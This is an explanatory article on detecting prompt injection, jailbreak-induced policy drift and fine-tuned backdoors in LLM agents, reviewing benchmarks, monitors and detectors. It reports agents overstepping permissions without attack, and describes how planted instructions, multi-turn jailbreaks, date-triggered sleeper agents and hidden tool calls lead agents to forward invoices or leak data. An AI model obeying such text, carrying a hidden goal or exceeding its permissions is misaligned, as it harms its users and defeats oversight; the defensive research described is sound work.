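# Detecting prompt injection, jailbreak-induced policy drift and fine-tuned hidden goals in LLM agents

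## How agents are compromised and what a detector can observe

An AI agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The agent reads messages, calls tools such as a mail client, a web browser or a command line, reads the results, and chooses its next step. People use agents to sort mail, write software and make payments, so an agent often has someone's passwords and permission to spend their money while it reads text that strangers wrote.

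An LLM agent can end up working against the person it serves. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a document the agent will read. In a jailbreak, a user persuades the model to break its rules, and the effect can outlast the message that caused it. Someone with access to training can also give the model a hidden goal before its users run it. An agent that leaks a confidential file may look the same from outside in all three cases, so a detector has to look for the cause in different places.

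### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's loop into six steps. The agent receives a system message, in which the developer sets out its job and rules, and a message from the user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may write out some reasoning. The model then generates a tool call, which gives a tool's name and the values to pass to it, for instance to search the inbox for a given sender. Software outside the model executes the call. The result, called the tool output, is added to the text the model reads at its next step, and the loop repeats. The agent's trajectory is the full ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

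All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* describes the conversion. A developer writes the conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role: system, user or assistant. A template joins the messages and inserts special tokens to mark where each turn begins or ends. The model then continues the sequence. If the developer leaves out the token that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

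The role markers are supposed to indicate how much authority each piece of text has. A system message outranks a user's message, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) says a tool output "should inform but not command". Models learn this ranking in training, but nothing in their architecture enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, where text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. David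 C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that kind.

Ye and colleagues wrote fake passages of reasoning in a model's own style, placed them in user messages and web pages, and found that models often acted on them as if they were their own reasoning. When the researchers reworded the passages to remove the style but keep the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The role markers were the same in both conditions, so the change in wording caused the drop.

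### Content, conversation and training

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a notation that helps to keep the threats apart. An agent's policy is its tendency to choose certain responses and actions in a given context, and he writes it as a conditional probability:

$$p_{\theta}(a \mid x, e, m, h)$$

Here *a* is the next output or action, *θ* is the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and *x* is the conversation so far. The environment *e* includes retrieved documents and tool outputs, *m* is any memory that persists between sessions, and *h* is the harness, the software that supplies the agent's prompts, tools and permissions. Prompt injection acts through *e*, a jailbreak acts through *x*, and a hidden goal is stored in *θ*.

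**Prompt injection** means planting instructions in content the agent reads, to make it do something its user did not request. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*, under the name "indirect prompt injection". Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that web page text invisible to human visitors could steer the Bing Chat assistant in Microsoft's browser when the assistant read the page. They also named email assistants as a target, since anyone can put text in front of one by sending a message. Some writers, including Wang and colleagues, also use the term "direct" prompt injection for attacks typed by the user, which are jailbreaks in the terms used here.

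Whether a sentence counts as an injection depends on what the user asked the agent to do. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the line "Send the completed report to the address below". An agent asked to summarise the document should not obey the line, but for an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. A detector that reads only the document has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong. A fair test therefore needs matched controls, which are harmless cases identical to the attacks except for the feature the detector should react to.

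An injection usually affects only the task during which the agent reads it, but Chang and colleagues describe two ways to make it last longer. An attacker can attach a condition, for example a line in an invoice telling the agent to send the invoice elsewhere only if the user asks to pay it. The instruction has no effect when the user asks for a summary, but it takes effect when the user asks to pay later in the session. An attacker can also get the agent to save the instruction in its long-term memory, as in a documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In a later session, the saved text may look like trusted guidance, with no sign that it came from an outside source.

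**A jailbreak** is user input that gets a model to do what its safety training or its operator's rules forbid. Typically the user presents a request in a framing such as role-play or a hypothetical scenario. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this framing as moving the model away from refusal without changing the request.

A jailbreak can affect requests other than the one it was built for. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attacked 15 chat models from 2023 and 2024 with harmful questions from a set of 320. They then asked each model ten unrelated harmful questions in the same conversation without renewing the attack. Depending on the attack method, the models answered on average an additional 9% to 12% of questions that they had not answered when attacked on those questions directly. Repetition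 may account for part of the gain, because the follow-ups also gave each model many more chances to give a harmful answer. The study covers only chat answers from old models, without tool use, so it gives a reason to look for lasting effects in agents but doesn't measure how common they are.

### What "policy drift" means

A lasting change of this kind has no agreed name. "Policy drift" is one candidate, but researchers use "drift" for several different things, often with no attacker involved. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) studies models that slide out of an assigned role over a long conversation, and cites work in which models began to stray from their instructions within eight rounds. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "goal drift" for an agent whose accumulated memories pull it away from its original instructions. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction*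 (2026) describes a form of drift with a component that remains even under idealised conditions.

Agents also overstep their permissions without any attack. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when the same tasks were run repeatedly under normal conditions, tasks that showed such drift once typically showed it in more than 80% of runs. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen in a multi-agent system, in which the rule "do not delete outside auth" turns into "clean up irrelevant files" as it passes through memory. Some of these shifts are easy to reverse. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small model began to break its word limit on the second turn, and a reminder of the rules on the fourth turn brought it back within the limit.

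Other uses of the term make the threats harder to tell apart. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) treats a jailbreak as an extreme case of drift, which gives the cause and its effect the same name. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) applies both "jailbreak" and "behavioral drift" to models whose weights someone has altered.

Here, policy drift means a change in the agent's policy that follows a jailbreak and persists over later steps or tasks, while the weights stay the same. It does not include ordinary forgetting in long conversations. But a detector that measures only how far an agent has moved from its early behaviour will also flag agents that have lost track of their instructions. To show that such a detector picks up the effect of a jailbreak, researchers also have to test it on long harmless conversations.

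### Hidden goals

A **hidden goal** is an aim or behaviour that someone trains into a model without telling its users. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Many hidden goals are backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. In Matsuoka's notation, the model follows a harmful policy when the trigger condition holds and an ordinary one otherwise. The trigger can be a rare phrase, a date, a combination of ordinary words or the presence of a certain tool.

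Evan Hubinger and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2024 with models they called sleeper agents, which they trained to behave helpfully under evaluation and harmfully in a different context, such as when the system message gave a different year. The behaviour survived safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that this kind of trigger looks entirely benign, unlike the odd strings of characters that set off earlier backdoors. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that if testers never present the trigger before an agent is released, they will see only correct behaviour. The experiment showed that such a model can exist and persist, but not how often anyone has planted this behaviour in a released model.

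An attacker can plant a hidden goal without working for the company that built the model. Developers often fine-tune agents on large collections of recorded agent runs from public sources, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an attacker can slip poisoned runs into those collections. In one variant, the poisoned runs teach the agent to call an untrusted service partway through a task and still return the right answer, so checking the final answers doesn't reveal the attack. Because the behaviour is stored in the weights, copies of the model have it too. It lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model, and further training does not always remove it.

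### One action with three causes

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that can read a mailbox and send messages, and the assistant forwards a batch of invoices to an address outside the company.

In one example of prompt injection, a user asks an agent only for a summary of new mail, but one message contains a line asking AI assistants to copy all invoices to a particular address.

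Another version of the example shows policy drift after a jailbreak. The mailbox contains nothing unusual, but an employee persuades the assistant over several turns that the company's rule against sending financial data outside does not apply to them. Some turns later, the employee asks it in an ordinary sentence to send the March invoices to the outside address, and the assistant no longer objects.

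In the last version, nothing in the mailbox or the conversation explains the transfer. Whoever fine-tuned the model trained it to forward invoices to that address after a certain date, which has passed.

The final tool call is the same each time, with the same recipient and attachments. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) makes the general point that an injected instruction and a poisoned model both lead to a proposed tool call. The assistant's account of its work may not help either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that, when triggered, adds a hidden tool call but leaves the reply to the user unchanged.

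An investigator who can rerun the assistant could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If the forwarding stops once the suspicious message is removed from the mailbox, the message caused it. If removing the message makes no difference but the assistant refuses the same request in a fresh conversation, the earlier turns caused it. If the forwarding continues with a clean mailbox and a fresh conversation, but stops when the investigator sets the clock back or substitutes another model, the weights are the likely source. A model's behavior varies from run to run, so each comparison needs many repetitions, and the investigator also has to clear the assistant's saved memory. Few people have the access needed to run all of these tests.

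Detection, which tries to establish whether an agent has been compromised, also differs from prevention, which blocks a harmful action whatever its cause. For example, Mellafe Zuvic's system refuses payments to any account not on a list the operator keeps outside the model's reach, without working out why the model proposed the payment. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises against relying on detection alone.

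### What a detector can read

The table sets out the kinds of evidence, who normally holds them, and what each threat could leave there.

| What the detector reads | Who can usually read it | Possible trace of an injection | Possible trace of policy drift | Possible trace of a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | The company deploying the agent | The planted instruction | The persuading turns | At most the trigger, which may look ordinary |
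| Activations | The model's developer; anyone running an open-weight model | A response to the planted instruction | A changed internal state in later turns | A response to the trigger, or signs of the goal itself |
| Actions | The deploying company; the provider of each tool, for its own tool | A call the user's task does not need | A call the agent would earlier have refused | A call that appears only under the trigger |
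| Whole trajectory | The deploying company | A link from a tool output to the unwanted call | A change in behaviour after certain turns | An action that nothing in the record explains |
| Weights | The developer; anyone who downloads an open-weight model | None | None | The trained-in behaviour |
| Training data | Whoever trained or fine-tuned the model | None | None | The examples that taught the behaviour |

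Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers often read them with a probe, a small and usually linear classifier trained on activations from known cases. A monitor is a separate system that reads an agent's run and flags what looks harmful, and it can work from logs alone.

The whole trajectory has its own row because some attacks show up only when a detector links several steps. Chang and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads one web page telling it to start a local web server for its files, then a second telling it to open that server to the internet. A filter that checks each page separately may pass both, but a monitor can connect them if the company kept the full record. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Failed calls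 are also worth checking because an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed.

Detection depends on access more than the table shows. A company that rents a model over the internet can search its own logs for injections and jailbreaks, but it cannot inspect the weights, where a hidden goal would be stored. Outside evaluators often have less access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they can frequently only send queries and read the replies, and even that requires the developer's consent. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that query-only methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors.

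The usual labels for access can mislead. "Black-box" access consistently means inputs and outputs only, but "grey-box" access has at least two meanings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a deployer's logs, prompts and tool-call records without the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* uses it for access that includes a limited view of those internals, including activations. A "grey-box detector" could therefore need either kind of evidence, so it is safer to name the evidence itself.

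### How to score a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at the false-positive rate an operator can accept. For example, a detector that scores 2% of harmless cases above every attack and the other 98% below every attack has an AUROC of 0.98. If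 the operator can accept a false-positive rate of only 1%, the threshold has to sit above all the attacks, so recall is zero.

How much an alarm is worth also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose an agent service handles a million tool outputs, of which 1% contain an injection. That makes 10,000 injected outputs and 990,000 harmless ones. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% the false alarms fall to 990, and about nine alarms in ten are real. In general, if *π* is the share of cases that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

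$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When *π* is small, the result depends mostly on *f*. In the example, raising recall from 95% to 100% adds 500 true alarms, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes 8,910 false alarms.

Computer security faced this problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson thought most operators would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false, and would then ignore the real alarms too.

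The 1% injection rate in the worked example may be too high, which would overstate the detector's precision. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases, checked the matches by hand, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. At that rate, a detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise roughly 1,000 false alarms for every eight true ones. The count is certainly too low, because a keyword search misses injections with unfamiliar wording. An agent whose owner has attracted a determined attacker may also meet injections far more often than this web-wide rate suggests. Many of the confirmed injections were site owners' instructions to automated visitors, for purposes such as protecting their content, and had little to do with theft.

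A detector's false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per tool output or per run. An agent may read 50 tool outputs in one run. If a detector has a 1% false-positive rate on each output and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 39% of harmless runs. At a rate of 0.1%, it will do so in about 5% of them. A false-positive rate that looks small for a single output can therefore stop an agent from finishing much of its ordinary work.

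Published rates also may not carry over to a new setting. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that the format of a tool output alone can change how often detectors raise false alarms. An attacker who knows which detector is in use can also reduce recall by adapting the attack to evade it.

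## Benchmarks of recorded agent runs: detecting injections from text and actions

A benchmark of recorded agent runs is a fixed set of trajectories with labels that mark the harmful runs and sometimes the harmful steps. Researchers test a detector by running it on the recordings and comparing its alarms with the labels. For prompt injection, the recordings usually start from a user's task paired with an attacker's task.

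### How AgentDojo runs become test cases

A common source of such pairings is AgentDojo, a test environment that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 user tasks for agents with office, banking, travel and Slack tools, and pairs them with attacker tasks to make 629 test cases. For example, a user might want a summary of recent payments while an attacker wants a transfer to another account. The software plants the attacker's request in a tool output that the agent will read while doing the user's task. In the strongest version of the attack, the planted text is written to look like a message from the user. After each run, the software checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's.

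AgentDojo scores agents rather than detectors, but its run logs are public. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) turned them into a test for monitors. It took 947 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task in which the planted text had reached the agent, and cut each recording off at that point. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, then wrote three kinds of ending, in which the agent carries out both tasks, carries out only the attacker's task, or refuses the injection and finishes the user's task. This produced 1,881 harmful runs and 947 harmless ones.

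These endings separate an attempted injection, where the planted text reaches the agent, from an obeyed one, where the agent also acts on it. Many attempts fail. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites a test in which an undefended agent of GPT-4o's class carried out 13.2% of AgentDojo's injections. Some attacks succeed only in part. *AgentDrift* also cites WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, in which simple injections diverted agents from the user's goal in up to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%.

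Operators can use alarms about attempted injections to identify sources to distrust, and alarms about obeyed injections to identify actions to undo. But a detector built for one can score badly on a benchmark that counts only the other, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the benchmark treats as an attack.

### Classifiers that read incoming text

The simplest detector is a classifier that scores each piece of incoming text by how much it resembles an attack. It takes little compute and can raise an alarm before the agent acts. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested how well such classifiers work when the setting changes in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. They used single prompts rather than agent runs, and their attack class included plain harmful requests as well as injections.

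They trained each classifier on 694 prompts from three public collections and tested it in four settings. The first used held-out prompts from the same collections. The second combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions. The third combined injections with harmless prompts from NotInject, which deliberately contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore" and "system". The fourth used Qualifire, a collection of 3,986 prompts, half of them injections.

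The table gives the AUROC for three of the classifiers, followed by recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. One classifier weighs the words and word pairs in a prompt. The other two are RoBERTa and DeBERTa, small language models fine-tuned for the task.

| Test setting | Word weights | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as in training | 0.90, 28% | 0.98, 55% | 0.99, 74% |
| Harmful requests against ordinary instructions | 0.67, 11% | 0.87, 44% | 0.85, 34% |
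| Injections against NotInject | 0.92, 23% | 0.83, 11% | 0.88, 35% |
| Qualifire | 0.74, 4% | 0.84, 10% | 0.82, 10% |

DeBERTa caught about three-quarters of attacks in the familiar setting and a tenth on Qualifire. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.99 to 0.82, so AUROC alone understates the drop in recall. The recall figures are rough because the familiar test set has only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate allows no false alarms. DeBERTa's recall on the NotInject test also varied widely between training runs.

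The simple word-weight classifier had the highest AUROC of the three on the NotInject test. Akinrele and Gowda think this is because the attacks in that test share distinctive wording. When they added features for phrases typical of attacks, the classifier's AUROC on this test fell from 0.92 to 0.78, probably because NotInject's harmless prompts also contain such phrases.

LLM Guard's injection scanner, a ready-made product used without retraining, was also unstable across tests. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 33% of the attacks in Qualifire, more than any of the researchers' own classifiers, but it caught 0.3% on the NotInject test.

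Results differ between settings partly because the task differs. A classifier that recognises requests for malware may not recognise a line telling an agent to disregard its user. The harmless examples matter as much as the attacks, because a detector that reacts to the word "ignore" can score well if no harmless example contains it. This study did not test another setting, an agent's emails, web pages and log files. The classifier also does not receive the agent's response, so it cannot detect whether the agent obeyed.

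### Checking an action against the user's request

Other methods check what the agent is about to do. Task Shield, by Jia and colleagues, tests whether each action fits the user's task. The email assistant, for example, was asked only to summarise new mail and came across a planted line about invoices. If it proposes forwarding the invoices, a second language model compares that call with the user's request. The call fails because forwarding invoices doesn't help summarise the mail, whereas a call to open the next message would pass.

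MELON, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), tests where an action came from. In the same example, it works as follows:

1. The agent reads the mail and proposes its next tool call, which is to forward the invoices.
2. MELON runs the agent again on the same tool outputs, but masks the user's request.
3. It compares the tool calls from the two runs.
4. If the run without the user's request also proposes forwarding the invoices, MELON flags the call as hijacked.

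The reasoning is that a call the agent makes without knowing the user's request must have come from the tool outputs. If the agent ignores the injection in the original run, that run contains no forwarding call to match, so MELON raises no alarm, as its designers intended. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, the designers observed that many injections fail to redirect the model and that flagging those would interrupt harmless work.

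The comparison should miss attacks that change only a detail of something the user asked for. If the user tells the agent to pay an invoice and planted text replaces the account number, the agent has no reason to pay anything in the masked run. The payment appears only in the other run, so it looks like the user's request. Task Shield has a similar difficulty, because the user did ask for a payment.

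Both methods slow agents down. In tests by Wang and colleagues on agents built with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, tasks took about 3.1 times as long with Task Shield and 1.9 times as long with MELON. MELON also more than doubled the amount of text given to the model.

### Monitors that read the whole run

A monitor that reads the trajectory can compare the request, the tool outputs and the actions without rerunning the agent. Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to compare such monitors on two kinds of attack. Its roughly 6,200 runs include the 2,828 injection runs made from AgentDojo. The rest concern decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful request into steps that each look harmless. These attacks are closer to jailbreaks than to injections because they come from the user.

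The split-up requests come from DecomposedHarm, an existing collection of 582 harmful and 583 harmless task sequences. Each harmful sequence has three to thirteen steps. Gemma 4 played the agent and generated the tool outputs. A harder version of the harmful runs inserts unrelated harmless requests between the steps. In 1,644 additional runs, called "refusal twins", the agent follows a harmful run up to some point and then refuses.

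The researchers wanted to know when a monitor raises its alarm as well as whether it does. An alarm after the agent has emailed stolen data is too late to stop it, while an alarm on the user's opening message could interrupt legitimate work. They therefore marked three points in each harmful run *τ*. *E* is the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful. *O* is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's final goal. *O*<sub>exec</sub> is the first tool call at or after *O*, which carries that goal out. The harm window runs from the first of these points to the last:

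$$W(\tau) = [E(\tau),\ O_{\text{exec}}(\tau)]$$

A monitor *M* gives messages a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and raises an alarm when a score reaches the threshold *θ*. If *t*\* is the position of its first alarm, or infinity if it never raises one, the aim is to

$$\max_{M,\theta}\ P\big(t^{*}(\theta) \in W(\tau) \mid \tau \text{ harmful}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(t^{*}(\theta) < \infty \mid \tau \text{ harmless}\big) \le 0.1$$

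The monitor should place its first alarm inside the window as often as possible while flagging at most 10% of harmless runs. Ordinary recall counts an alarm anywhere in a harmful run, so it doesn't distinguish well-timed alarms from early or late ones.

One run in the benchmark has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The user asks the agent to draft an email to a company's staff, send it, collect the passwords that come back, and pass on stolen data. The agent writes the phishing email at message 14, starts sending it at message 25, and emails the data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68.

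#### Rating the conversation or the action

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen used general-purpose language models with different prompts, and three used guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with monitors built on other model families, in case Gemma had an advantage in judging text that Gemma had written. The table shows four of the 17 configurations, all using Gemma 4. "In window" is the share of harmful runs in which the first alarm fell inside the harm window.

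| What the monitor reads, and what it rates | Split requests: AUROC | Recall | In window | Injections: AUROC | Recall | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current message; the agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
| The run so far; the intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | none | none |
| The run so far; the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
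| Quotations picked out by another model; the quotations | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |

The second and third configurations read the same conversation. On injections, the one that rated its content had an AUROC of 0.521, close to guessing, while the one that rated the agent's action reached 0.985. On split-up requests, the change in wording lowered AUROC by only 0.008. Smaller models kept some of the benefit. In one family, the action monitor fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion, while the content monitor scored between 0.58 and 0.71 at every size.

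The content monitor scored 0.521 because it could not tell an obeyed injection from a refused one; the score does not mean that it failed to notice injections. Every harmless run in the injection set contains an injection that the agent refused, so both classes contain suspicious text. Even at its strictest threshold, the monitor flagged 63% of the harmless runs, so the table has no recall for it at a 10% false-positive rate. An operator who wanted to hear about every attempt might count many of those false alarms as correct.

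The injection set also has no runs without an injection, the most common case, so its false-positive rates are measured on refused attacks rather than everyday work. The 10% limit is generous too. If a monitor flagged 10% of ordinary runs and one run in a hundred contained an obeyed injection, only about one alarm in eleven would be real, even with recall of 99.7%.

#### Early alarms and refused requests

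Timing was poor on the split requests. The best configuration raised its first alarm within the window in half of the harmful runs, and nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early. The researchers also chose each threshold on the same runs they used to score it. When they set thresholds on separate data, the share of well-timed alarms on split requests fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

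Some of those early alarms would still be useful. In the phishing example, an alarm at message 14, when the agent writes the fraudulent email, doesn't count as well timed because the window opens at message 25. Pramod and colleagues read 21 early alarms and found that something harmful preceded all but one, although many concerned preparation rather than direct harm. Allowing alarms up to four messages early raised the well-timed share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five configurations they tried. The start of the window is also uncertain, because a language model labeled it. When the researchers had a different model relabel 40 runs, the two labels matched exactly in 67.5% of them.

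The refusal twins tested whether monitors react to what the agent does or to how bad the request sounds. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that rated actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the runs on most models. The monitor that rated content did worse on the refusal itself, typically giving it a suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. For a system that stops runs automatically, these flags are false alarms, since nothing harmful was going to happen. A team looking for malicious users might still want to see the flagged runs.

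### Labelling every step

Pinjari and Saint-Germain labelled runs in finer detail. AgentDrift contains 12,536 runs with 71,024 steps, in settings that cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. A step consists of the agent's stated reasoning, a tool call and the tool's output. Each step has one of four labels:

- **benign**: the step serves the user's task
- **injection point**: the tool output contains an injection that the agent later obeys
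- **hijacked**: the action serves the attacker
- **failed injection**: the tool output contains an injection that the agent refuses

In one run, a user asks to apply for a loan. A fee-lookup tool returns the fees along with a made-up policy telling the agent to send sensitive information to an outside address. That step is the injection point. At the next step, labelled hijacked, the agent registers the outside address as a payee.

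Of the 5,536 attacked runs, 3,136 are full hijacks, in which every later step serves the attacker. In 1,500 partial hijacks, the agent obeys the attacker for one or two steps and then recovers. In 900 delayed attacks, the agent continues the user's task and takes one hijacked step later. The harmless runs include 1,500 refused injections and 1,500 "hard negatives", where legitimate content looks suspicious, such as a colleague's request to forward a report to the company's own audit address.

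#### How the labels were checked

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote each run from a specification for that type of run. It produced the whole run in a single response, including the tool outputs and the labels, so no agent performed these tasks. A program then rejected any run with an impossible sequence of labels or a tool that did not belong in the run's setting.

The researchers next asked the same model to review every run. It approved only 6 of the 1,500 hard negatives, because it mistook their suspicious wording for real attacks. It approved 3.6% of the full hijacks, and often reported that labels were in the wrong order when a program could confirm that they were not. The researchers did not use its verdicts, and instead read 1,200 runs themselves, finding every step correctly labelled in 99.6% of them. This is a warning for other benchmarks that rely on a language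 model to confirm their labels, especially since the benchmark and the monitors it tests could then make the same mistakes.

#### DriftNet

In *DriftNet*, the same two researchers (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) then trained a detector on these labels. It needs only the log of a run and a list of the user's contacts. It first uses an existing language model to turn the text of each step into a list of numbers. It then adds four numbers describing the email and web addresses in the agent's tool call, including whether they are unknown to the user. A small neural network processes all the steps together and predicts both whether the agent obeyed an injection and a label for each step.

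The researchers tested DriftNet on 1,722 runs whose user tasks did not appear in training. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on six features, such as the number of suspicious keywords and outside recipients.

| Share of runs flagged | Simple classifier | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| All attacked runs | 57.9% | 98.5% |
| Full hijacks | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijacks | 11.1% | 98.6% |
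| Delayed attacks | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Refused injections | 17.0% | 0% |
| Hard negatives | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Other harmless runs | 9.0% | 1.5% |

DriftNet also found the exact injection point in 98.7% of attacked runs. The steps it marked as hijacked overlapped the true ones by 0.979 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

Several regularities in AgentDrift make these results look better than they would on less predictable runs. In most of the corpus, each pair of invented user and company appears mainly in one type of run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain ignored behaviour and labelled each test run with the type that its user and company had in training. This classified 86.9% of the test runs correctly, against 55.0% for always guessing "harmless". DriftNet's four address features do not reveal the user or company, but its text input contains their names.

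The position of the injection is also predictable. It falls at step 3 in 2,850 of the 3,136 full hijacks, and at step 2 in all but three of the other attacked runs. Guessing the step from the attack type alone, without reading the tool outputs, would therefore be right about 95% of the time, so 98.7% is less impressive than it seems.

DriftNet probably scored perfectly on refused injections because it learned to recognise the agent's explanations for refusing. The specification required an explanation for each refusal, and these average 54 words, much longer than the agent's usual reasoning. The specification also required an agent recovering from a partial hijack to state what had gone wrong, which a detector can learn to recognise too. Real agents may ignore an injection without mentioning it, and nobody has tested DriftNet on such runs.

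The researchers read all 12 attacks that DriftNet missed. In nine of them, the tool output labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, so the detector had little to detect. Nine faulty labels among 775 attacked runs give an error rate of at least 1.2%, higher than the 0.4% that the manual audit suggested for the whole corpus.

### When agents should follow instructions they find

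Wang and colleagues object that many defences treat any instruction in a tool output as an attack, although users often ask agents to follow a document's instructions, such as the setup steps for a software project. Users also ask for actions that depend on what the agent finds, such as booking a trip only if the forecast is good. By the researchers' count, 34 of 41 published defences could not support such tasks. All five benchmarks they reviewed, including AgentDojo, used only tasks that the user's request specifies completely. A defence that ignores everything in tool outputs would do well on those benchmarks but be of little use in practice.

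As a remedy they built AgentPI, a benchmark in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. It has five kinds of task, each with an attack to match. The attacker may:

- switch the tool that the agent calls
- change a value that the agent copies from a tool output
- state a false fact so that the agent takes the wrong branch of an "if" instruction
- disturb a calculation, such as finding the lowest price
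- add commands to a file that the user told the agent to follow

The researchers tested Task Shield, MELON and several other defences. MELON cut the success rate of attacks that switched tools or added commands to a trusted file to close to zero. The other three kinds of attack often succeeded against every defence. They lead to calls that look legitimate, such as a payment the user requested but with the wrong account number. Checking whether the agent should make a payment at all does not reveal this error. Progent, which limits tool calls by written rules, also stopped most tool switching, but agents using it completed fewer than 30% of their tasks when there was no attack.

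AgentDrift defines an attack by whom the action serves, so a run can contain instructions in a tool output and still be harmless, as the hard negatives are. The dataset was also meant to include three of AgentPI's attack types (changed values, false branches and corrupted reasoning), but this mostly failed because Llama tended to write the same attack whatever it was asked for. About half of the runs in each of these groups sent something to an outside address, nearly as many as in the group meant to show data theft. DriftNet caught every false-branch attack in its test, but many of those were probably ordinary data theft.

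AttriGuard, another 2026 method, reruns the agent with the influence of tool outputs reduced to test whether untrusted content caused a tool call. This can identify what caused an action, but not whether the user authorised it. If a user says "do what the note says", the note will rightly cause the next action. The detector still has to decide how much authority the user meant to give the note, which it can't determine from the note or the action. The Oxford injection set avoids this problem because its attacks always ask for a task separate from the user's.

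### What fixed recordings can test

Recordings let researchers test every detector on identical runs and know exactly where each attack began. They also allow controlled comparisons. In the Oxford injection set, runs where the agent obeys the injection and runs where it refuses share the same text up to the injection, so a monitor can separate them only by what the agent does next. The contrast between rating content and rating actions is therefore the best-supported result here. However, the endings came from a model that was told to obey or refuse, and an agent actually misled by an injection may reason and act differently.

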